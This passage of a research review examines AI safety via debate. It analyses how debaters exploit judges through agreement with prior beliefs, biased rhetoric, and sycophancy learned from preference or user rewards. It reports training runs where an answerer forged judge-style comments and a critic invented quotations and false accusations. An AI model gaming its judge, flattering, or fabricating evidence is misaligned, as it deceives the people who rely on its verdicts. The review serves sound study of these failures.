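In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) objected that earlier experiments had shown people a single frame, although in politics people usually hear competing ones. They asked people about issues such as whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally, with the question stressing free speech, public safety or both. People who heard one frame moved toward it, while those who heard both tended to take the position that fitted their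 existing values.

Chong and Druckman (2007) found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* that the effect of competing frames depends on their strength. They used a similar question about a rally and another about limits on urban growth, and tested beforehand which frames people found convincing. Opposing frames of similar strength roughly cancelled out. When one frame was stronger, it usually prevailed, and repeating the weaker one did little to help it.

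If a judge hears two tailored cases and they cancel out, the result is the same as in the worked model when both debaters gain equally. They keep flattering her, but her verdict doesn't change.

Chong and Druckman measured strength by people's reactions, and a frame can be convincing without being well supported. If the stronger case in this sense wins, the verdict depends on which position is easier to present in a way the judge finds convincing. The debater with the better evidence would still need the judge to find that evidence convincing.

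If the judge falls back on her own values, neither debater gains much by tailoring arguments to her, but the side that already fits her values has an advantage. A protagonist in an open debate would then do best by choosing that side. Competition would have reduced the reward for tailoring arguments, but not the reward for choosing a side that suits the judge.

It is not clear, however, that a conservative judge could rely on her values. In the rally experiment, the two frames appealed to different values, which let people choose between them. Two debaters who both tailored their case to her would appeal to the same values. One would say that background checks help the police keep guns from felons, and the other that they burden law-abiding owners. Her conservatism gives her a reason to accept either argument, so she may have to decide on the facts, or on which debater sounds more like her.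 Neither framing study tailored its messages to individuals, so they don't show which she would use.

### Pointing out the tailoring

In the worked model, an opponent could deter tailoring by exposing it, but only if exposure succeeded in well over half of debates. There is little reason to expect a bare warning to succeed that often. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that researchers who labelled messages as AI-generated did not find that the label made them less persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought they were facing an AI moved further toward its side than those who thought they were facing a person. This is only a correlation, and people may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it argued well.

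Unlike an opponent's accusation, a label identifies only who wrote the message, not whether the writer adapted it to the reader. People who do not mind hearing from a machine may still resent one that studied them first. The label also comes from a neutral party, whereas a judge may discount an opponent's accusation because she knows the opponent gains from making it.

Unlike a label, an opponent can also supply what the other debater left out. A debater who says "My opponent is telling you what conservatives like to hear" is asking the judge to punish a motive, while one who says "My opponent has not mentioned that enforcement may require a record of sales" gives her a fact to weigh. The second objection would probably win more votes, since people in these experiments responded to information more than to any other style of argument. But it works only against tailoring by omission. If the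 first debater merely opened with a sheriff instead of a doctor, the opponent has no missing fact to supply.

### From a change of attitude to a verdict

These experiments measure what people believe after a conversation, while a debate judge decides which debater wins. A judge could be persuaded that background checks are a bad idea and still think that the debater defending them argued better. Being told to reward the truth might make her more resistant to tailoring than survey participants, or it might have little effect if she mistakes an argument that fits her views for a good one.

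A verdict is a kind of action, so it may respond to different techniques from a rating of one's own opinion. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, the models' advantage did extend to an action. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 14.7 pence more than professional canvassers did. But the researchers also cite earlier work in which a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action.

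A judge is more exposed to persuasion than the survey results might suggest, because she normally gives her verdict straight after the debate, when the effect is largest. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The debater is rewarded for the immediate verdict even if the judge would later change her mind.

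A verdict also reduces an opinion on a scale to a choice between two sides, which can hide a small effect or magnify it. Suppose each judge votes for the side of the midpoint her final opinion falls on, and tailoring moves every opinion 0.43 points toward one side on a 100-point scale. If opinions are spread evenly across the scale, about 0.43% of verdicts change. If two able debaters have left them spread evenly between 45 and 55, the same shift changes 4.3%. Tailoring that barely registers in a survey could therefore matter in close debates, where each debater has the most to gain from an extra vote.

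## Debates before judges with prior beliefs and biases

Three other experiments put people in the position of a debate judge. Two recorded the judges' prior beliefs, which makes it possible to estimate how much a debater gains by arguing for what the judge already believes.

### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and skeptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges for their beliefs about COVID-19. From a survey of 650 people in the United States, they selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks.

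Each judge first said whether the claim was true or false. The judge then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a GPT-4o consultant with an assigned answer. Debate judges could question the debaters after each round. All judges then gave a second verdict. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
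|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The gap was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate, so it does not show that debate works less well on skeptics. A direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two methods was also not significant (p = 0.13).

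The comparison between debate and consultancy has another weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had participated. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. This could account for some of debate's advantage over consultancy, but not for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, which compares the debate judges with themselves.

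### What being on the judge's side is worth

Rahman and colleagues report how accurate the judges were but not how often each advocate won, so the win rates below are calculated from their published percentages.

When a consultant argued for the answer the judge had already given, the judge ended up siding with the consultant in about 86% of sessions, compared with about 60% when the consultant argued against that answer. The researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, so this gap of about 27 percentage points is good evidence that the agreement itself helped. The two rates are close to the 86% and 55% in the worked model of a lone adviser, but this is a coincidence.

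In the debates, mainstream judges changed their answer 24.1% of the time and skeptics 28.2%, or about 26% overall. So the debater who defended the judge's first answer won about 74% of debates.

Part of that 74% comes from the correct answer winning, because the judges' first answers were right 63% of the time. Combining the rates of change with the accuracy figures separates the two influences.

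| Position the model defended | Lone consultant won | Debater won |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the judge's first answer | 90% | 85% |
| False, and the judge's first answer | 81% | 55% |
| True, against the judge's first answer | 75% | 45% |
| False, against the judge's first answer | 51% | 15% |

The debater defending the right answer won 85% of the time when the judge began with that answer, but only 45% of the time when the judge began with the wrong one. Agreeing with the judge therefore still helps a debater who faces an opponent. If these debaters had been free to choose sides, agreeing with the judge would have won far more often than disagreeing when she was right, and slightly more often when she was wrong. The second difference could be due to chance, since the judge began with the wrong answer in only about 165 debates, but even equal odds would give a debater no reason to prefer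 the right answer when the judge doesn't believe it.

When researchers assign the sides, a debater can't choose the answer the judge already favors, but the debater assigned to that answer still has an advantage.

The table also shows that a lone consultant arguing for a falsehood talked judges out of a correct answer 51% of the time, while a debater facing an opponent did so only 15% of the time. But the opponent also made it harder to correct judges who were wrong, because it defended their mistake. A consultant arguing for the truth changed their minds 75% of the time, compared with 45% for a debater.

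Because half of the consultants were defending the false answer, judges who began wrong ended up right at similar rates, in 46% of consultancy sessions and 45% of debates. Judges who began right ended up wrong in 31% of consultancy sessions and 15% of debates. Debate's entire advantage in this experiment therefore came from judges who began right and stayed right. That is a benefit, but the worry about flattery mainly concerns judges who are wrong and want to be told they are right.

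These numbers probably overstate how much prior beliefs biased judges in the debates. Judges chose their own first answers, so the claims they got right at the start may have been easier to defend, and the judges who got them right may have been better at following evidence. Asking judges for an answer before the debate may also have committed them to it and made them harder to persuade. The first objection applies less to the 27-point gap in consultancy, but the second applies just as much.

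The judge's lean also comes from her answer on a particular claim, not from her membership of a group. A skeptic who thinks masks are useless has no obvious reason to deny that a cloth mask is worse than a surgical one. A debater could learn the judge's answer from an opinion cue, but it would often have to guess if it knew only that she was a skeptic. In the gun debate, hearing that the judge opposes background checks would help it much more than hearing that she is a conservative.

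### What the debaters knew about the judge

The prompts for the debates with human judges contain no information about the judge. The 74% therefore reflects the judges' prior leanings rather than arguments fitted to a profile. Some tailoring was still possible, because the debaters could read the judge's questions, and the prompt told them to heed those questions and to put winning ahead of complete honesty. For example, a judge who asked why anyone should trust the vaccine manufacturers would have revealed much about their own views.

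Rahman and colleagues used model judges to test whether showing debaters the judge's profile affects accuracy. They gave each GPT-4o judge the profile of one of their human participants, including age, politics, religion and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person. In one condition, the debaters also saw the profile and were told to use it to their advantage. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the profile and 77.3% when they did not.

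The 1.2-point gap is too small to support the paper's suggestion that debate works especially well when debaters know the judge. If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as the human results do, the standard error of the difference is nearly three points. The printed prompt that included the profile also had stricter rules about citing evidence, so the profile was not the only thing that changed.

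The small gap also doesn't show that the debaters ignored the profile. Both debaters had the profile, so their gains from tailoring may have cancelled out, as in the worked model. Rahman and colleagues do not compare the arguments debaters wrote for different profiles, but they did classify the arguments used before human judges. Debaters relied on conflicting evidence equally often before both groups of judges (67% of claims) and seldom tried to build rapport. But those debaters did not know which group they were facing, so they had little opportunity to treat the groups differently.

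### Unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 on subjects that most people have only weak beliefs about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, one true and one false, about US policy on supersonic flight. After that, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 over the specific claims and chose again. The debaters had assigned sides and, as before, did not know what the judge believed.

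Among the 92 people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The evidence that debate improved these judgments is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy. The debate group began ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups differed by about nine points, which could be chance in samples of this size.

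The judge's first answer mattered here too. After the debate, 20.65% of judges had moved from the false claim to the true one, and 4.35% had moved the other way. The remaining 75% kept their first answer, so the debater defending that answer won 75% of debates. This is almost the same rate as in the COVID-19 debates, even though the COVID-19 claims were far more contentious.

Of the 54 judges who initially believed the false claim, about 65% still chose it at the end. Across the two experiments, the false side won roughly 58% of the 219 debates in which the judge initially believed it. Overall accuracy can therefore improve even when a debater facing a mistaken judge is still more likely to win by arguing for what the judge already believes.

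A judge can lean towards an answer for reasons other than her own view of the question. In *Confirmation bias*, people who saw a model's answers and then researched them online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. The main experiment involved no debate, but it suggests a reason not to tell judges in open debates which debater chose its side. A judge who knows this may assume that the model believes that debater's answer and favour it for that reason, whatever her own politics.

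### When a model plays the believer

Carro and colleagues also gave several models a true or false general belief in the system prompt and had them judge the same debates.

| Judge told to hold the false belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

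Debate strengthened the false belief in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 and weakened it in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The change in the table for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The shift toward the assigned belief was larger when the researchers asked about a different claim on the same topic after the debate, though its significance had not been corrected for multiple tests. A consultant helped the misinformed Claude judge more than debate did, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21%.

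Results were also mixed when judges were not assigned a belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The judges probably already knew many of the answers, so the stronger ones had little to learn from a debate.

When Claude Sonnet 4 simulated a judge who held the false belief, the false side won 92% of debates, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it won 80%. Human judges who held the false general belief chose the false claim after 56% of debates. Training against the simulated judges would reward a debater for siding with the judge much more heavily than training against human judges would.

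The assigned beliefs may not have worked as beliefs. The prompt told the judge model to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been weighing these two instructions. Obedience to instructions complicates the experiments on debaters in the same way.

The COVID-19 profiles had no such effect, since GPT-4o judges with profiles were more accurate than both the human judges and GPT-4o without a profile. This is probably because the profiles described the person and some related opinions, whereas Carro and colleagues' prompts stated a belief that nearly settled the question. If so, how strongly a simulated judge rewards agreement depends on how the researchers write the persona.

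Giving GPT-4o the participants' profiles also did not make it judge much like them. After debates, it agreed with a participant 66.1% of the time when it had that participant's profile and 67.9% of the time when it had no profile. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time by chance. A debater that learned to please these simulated judges might therefore have learned little about how to please people.

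### Rhetoric that exploits any judge

The judge's beliefs are only one source of systematic error. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests four weaknesses that people of any politics may share: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon, and favouring longer arguments. In its debates about detective stories with known solutions, one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story.

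For each of four stories, the researchers had a model write an ordinary debate, then versions in which one side's arguments targeted one of the weaknesses. That side was right in some versions and wrong in others. Each of the 369 participants read a single debate and named the culprit.

The biased rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side with an even chance of winning would win about 59% of the time by using it. The estimates for the four types of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, and the types showed no sign of differing. The experiment supports the claim that presentation can sway a debate judge, but it does not establish which kinds do.

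The study's design probably makes the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues tested each biased version on six model judges. They kept a version only if at least one model moved toward the biased side and none moved away, and they regenerated any version that failed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model judge. This selection is a fair imitation of training, which also keeps whatever wins, but the result is weak evidence of how well a first attempt would do.

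The opponent also never answered the biased rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the other side's turns as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent was replying to arguments that the judge had not read. Liu and colleagues suggest that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, but the opponent in their debates could not point out a fallacy or adopt the same style. The result measures what a debater gains when only one side exploits the judge and nobody objects.

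The study does provide some evidence on whether exposing biased rhetoric could work. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Only 30% correctly identified the biased side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). People who notice the rhetoric may discount it, and an opponent could help more people notice it. But the question came after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

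Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed order, with that debater first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap looks larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but it may exist only because the two stories where that debater spoke first were easier to solve.

None of the rhetoric was fitted to an individual judge, so these results concern judge exploitation rather than tailoring to a known person. Liu and colleagues suggest that personalisation would leave more room for manipulation, but it added less than half a point in the large persuasion experiments, so a big additional effect on human judges seems unlikely. They also told the models to use this rhetoric, so their results don't show whether models would learn it when trained against a judge.

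Participants whose explanations of their verdicts focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to start with such evidence might therefore help, though people who look for it unprompted may just be better judges.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues tested whether a jury could offset a single judge's bias by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' stated confidence. Most of this improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the same conditions were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only a few percentage points.

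The makeup of the jury mattered more. Juries were right 83% of the time after the debate when most members held the true general belief, and 42% of the time when most held the false one. A majority vote cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors that most of the jury shares.

A majority vote can make an error more likely when the judges share the same false belief. In Carro and colleagues' debates, a judge who began with the false claim kept it about 65% of the time. If three such judges decided independently, the false side would win a majority about 72% of the time. If one of the three had instead begun with the true claim, and kept it as often as judges who began with it did in the experiment, the false side would win only about 47% of the time.

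Deliberating in groups did not make the human jurors more accurate, although they became more confident. Their accuracy was 63.0% before deliberation and 62.2% afterwards. On panels made of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to conform, and those in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Deliberation did help one panel, made up of seven judges drawn from different models with different personas, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

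*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper that Carro and colleagues cite, also recommends diverse juries and warns that a jury with shared biases offers little protection. None of the jury experiments told the debaters who the jurors were, so they don't show how debaters would respond to a mixed panel, but the incentives are fairly clear. A protagonist in the gun debate who faces three conservatives can side with all of them by opposing background checks. If the jurors are a conservative, a progressive and a moderate, no side suits all three, and an argument that opens with a sheriff may win one vote and lose another. The protagonist would still gain by working out which juror is likely to cast the deciding vote and writing for that juror.

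## Training experiments with and without an opposing debater

The debaters in the COVID-19, supersonic-flight and detective-story experiments argued from prompts, and losing one debate did not change how they argued the next. In training, by contrast, a judge scores a model's many attempts, and each update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit any weakness in the judge that raises its score. Most experiments on this kind of learning have no opposing debater and take their scores from paid raters, users or model judges.

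### Agreement in human preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether sycophancy comes from the human preferences that developers use in training. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was better written and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices.

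Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. On the worked model's scale, going from 50% to 56% is a gain of 0.24, while the model assumes 0.4 for tailoring. The crowdworkers also favored truthful responses, so training on their choices would push a model toward both agreement and truthfulness.

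Developers often train a preference model on such choices and let it score responses in place of people. Sharma and colleagues tested the one used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user's mistake to a bare correction 95% of the time. It may partly have been favoring fuller responses, because the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had chosen each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to skilled sycophancy.

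Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but were less reliable on the harder misconceptions. They were rating replies to somebody else's mistake, so their errors show that a well-written falsehood can persuade a third party. This is a different weakness from liking to be agreed with, and a debate judge with no view on the question could make the same errors.

Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the preference model picked the best of up to 32 responses, two kinds of sycophancy fell. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, although some of this sycophancy was present beforehand. The researchers also made a second version of the preference model by adding a request for truthful responses to the conversation it scored. This version consistently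 picked less sycophantic responses, which suggests that telling a judge to reward the truth helps somewhat.

The general preference for agreement looks weaker in newer data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 points among users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points among annotators from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

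The background-check question belongs to a less reassuring category, contested moral or interpersonal claims, where the differences were 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points. The gap between Chatbot Arena and the international annotators may come from the people, the examples or the role they were given. Chatbot Arena users were rating answers to their own questions, so their preferences may be weak evidence of what they would reward as judges.

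### Rewards from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users rewarded manipulative responses and others did not. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by cues in their backgrounds and manipulated only the users who rewarded it, even when those users made up just 2% of the population.

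In another of the paper's settings, users asked about politics and the model had to infer their opinions from the questions. The model already agreed with users often, and training made the agreement stronger, even when their views were extreme. Filtering the training data with a model judge reduced manipulation in some settings but led to subtler forms of it in others.

Training can thus teach a model to treat people differently according to what each rewards, which is how a debater would learn to tailor its arguments to judges. However, Williams and colleagues built the difference between users into their simulation, and the large persuasion experiments suggest that human judges would give a debater a much weaker signal to learn from.

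A deployed system has also become more sycophantic after developers changed its rewards. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

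OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

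This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that isolates the new reward from the other changes, such as updates to memory and newer data. It is still useful evidence that rewarding user approval can make a deployed model more prone to flattery when other rewards stop counteracting it. A debate verdict is also short-term feedback, and debate relies on the opponent to counteract the incentive to flatter.

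### Model judges without an opponent

Developers increasingly use models as judges, and the instructions they write can accidentally reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, another small open model, with a model judge that graded responses by written criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one set of criteria promoted the value and another promoted its opposite. The prompts used to generate the criteria did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

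After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote a value wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on its opposite. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at 1,000. The researchers had searched for values that would produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the three-point gap is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary judge instructions. The result does suggest that asking a debate judge to reward respect or empathy could encourage flattery, even if the judge has no political leanings.

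Models can also exploit a judge that reasons before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers scored well by producing outputs that fooled model judges. The same outputs also did well on a widely used benchmark.

### Earlier work on stronger debaters

The first experiments on stronger debaters tested whether skill at winning would help the judge find the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters were made more persuasive through prompts and by selecting among several possible arguments, without any training. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher who worked on the follow-up, reports that judges became more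 accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants, who argue without an opponent, got better at it.

The talk also notes that the model judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model to debate and used a better-calibrated judge. Judge accuracy again rose as the debaters improved, and none of the consultancy versions produced a significant gain. They present this as the first time that training debaters increased judge accuracy. An earlier attempt had produced no significant increase.

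These results are evidence against the fear that a debater trained to win will always mislead the judge more. But the researchers assigned the sides, and the judge had quotations from the story to check. The experiments measure whether the judge picks the right answer, not which answer a trained model would give if it could choose. The speaker similarly distinguishes improving the supervisor's accuracy from training models to be accurate themselves.

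### Adding a critic to the training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its answer. "Reward hacking" means raising a score by exploiting errors in the scoring, which here is judge exploitation. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers used competition-style maths problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of the training and used them only to measure what the model had learned.

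In the debate protocol, an answerer proposed a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge accepted or rejected the final answer. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both roles under different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each exchange. If a share r of the votes favored the answerer, the answerer's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for length and formatting.

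The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts right answers the judge accepted, TN counts wrong answers it rejected, FP counts wrong answers it accepted, and FN counts right answers it rejected. A coefficient of 1 means the judge was always right, and 0 means its verdicts were unrelated to the truth. Unlike accuracy, the coefficient stays low for a judge that accepts nearly everything when most answers are right.

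| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Reward rose while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge held up much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic added 2.1 points, closing about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the higher peak, because developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall on questions without known answers, so they would not know when to stop training.

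Without a critic, the answerer learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its responses contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote with unearned authority and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the answerer did not develop most of these tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

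The comparison between training with and without a critic has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had only one run on true answers. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is too confident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. In the debate runs, they also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train the answerer. Slower training could by itself delay judge exploitation.

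Another test makes it less likely that slow training alone explains the results. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's accuracy then held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the answerer could also reply to the critic. The last two conditions involve two-player training, so the lower learning rate can't easily explain the advantage of the reply. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge with a critic.

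Giving the judge a second text to read did not prevent exploitation. In another experiment without a critic, the judge compared two independent solutions to the same problem and chose the one it considered better. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. In preliminary debate runs, critics that did not learn alongside the answerer were no better than having no critic. Protection seems to require an opponent that attacks the answer and adapts as the answerer does.

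### How the critic learned to win

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and could still sometimes dominate, although the answerer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

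Even with the limits, only some of the critic's objections were good. It pointed out steps that the answerer had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the answerer's solution and falsely accused the answerer of misreading the problem. When allowed to reply, the answerer used capital letters and made accusations. The judge still made better decisions with the reply than without it, so debate can help even when both debaters behave badly.

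In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a critic that lies. After training, developers would keep only the answerer's first response, so the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on that response. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. They concede that their critic fell short of this ideal and that a word limit may prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

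Their defence is convincing for maths, where a correct and clear solution is usually the best protection against any attack. It is weaker for the gun question. If the judge is a conservative, the critic can easily attack an answer in favour of background checks by warning her about a registry, whether or not the law creates one. The answerer could protect itself by giving the answer she already likes, in which case training against the critic would teach it to flatter her.

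A word limit would not prevent a debater from appealing to the judge's politics, because such an appeal can take one sentence. The limit worked in the maths experiment because the critic was exploiting the judge's preference for length.

The critic's training also shows that an instruction can have little effect when the reward favors different behavior. The researchers prompted one version of the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic prompted only to make the strongest case against the answer. Similarly, when the researchers told the answerer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more votes.

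If a habit of flattery carried over from chat can fade in the same way, sycophancy in chat will predict debaters' behavior better early in training than late in training. But the evidence concerns habits that came from a prompt, which Kenton and colleagues call a relatively mild test. Habits from months of assistant training may be harder to remove.

The critic had difficulty convincing the judge even when it could identify wrong answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained it with true answers and rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdict. A critic would probably have the same difficulty exposing flattery.

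### A similar experiment with a worse critic

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths problems with a similar protocol and a weaker model as judge. Comparing the two experiments, Kenton and colleagues report that the answerer's accuracy rose there too, but judge exploitation got worse during training as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

An answerer can improve even when the judge often rejects correct answers. Suppose the critic's objections lower the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for right answers and from 60% to 20% for wrong ones. With or without the critic, the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so training favours right answers. The answerer's accuracy can therefore rise while the judge becomes less reliable, so researchers need to measure both the answerer's accuracy and the judge's reliability.

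Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments mainly to how much the models had left to learn. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of their easier problems, and the judge could already assess most answers. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or short pieces of text. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all the model parameters.

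This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two teams, and no experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. Kenton and colleagues' strict word limits could be at least as important, because without those limits their own critic took over the debates. The critics in both experiments also gained whenever an answer was rejected, even a correct one, and could read the solution before attacking it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton recognise that the order of the turns gives the critic an advantage.

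Critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were not trained on verdicts and could agree with the answer. In three of five debater-judge pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Debate had no significant effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A critic that is allowed to agree has less reason to invent faults, but rewarding it for winning would give it a reason to do so.

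### Maths problems and a judge without politics

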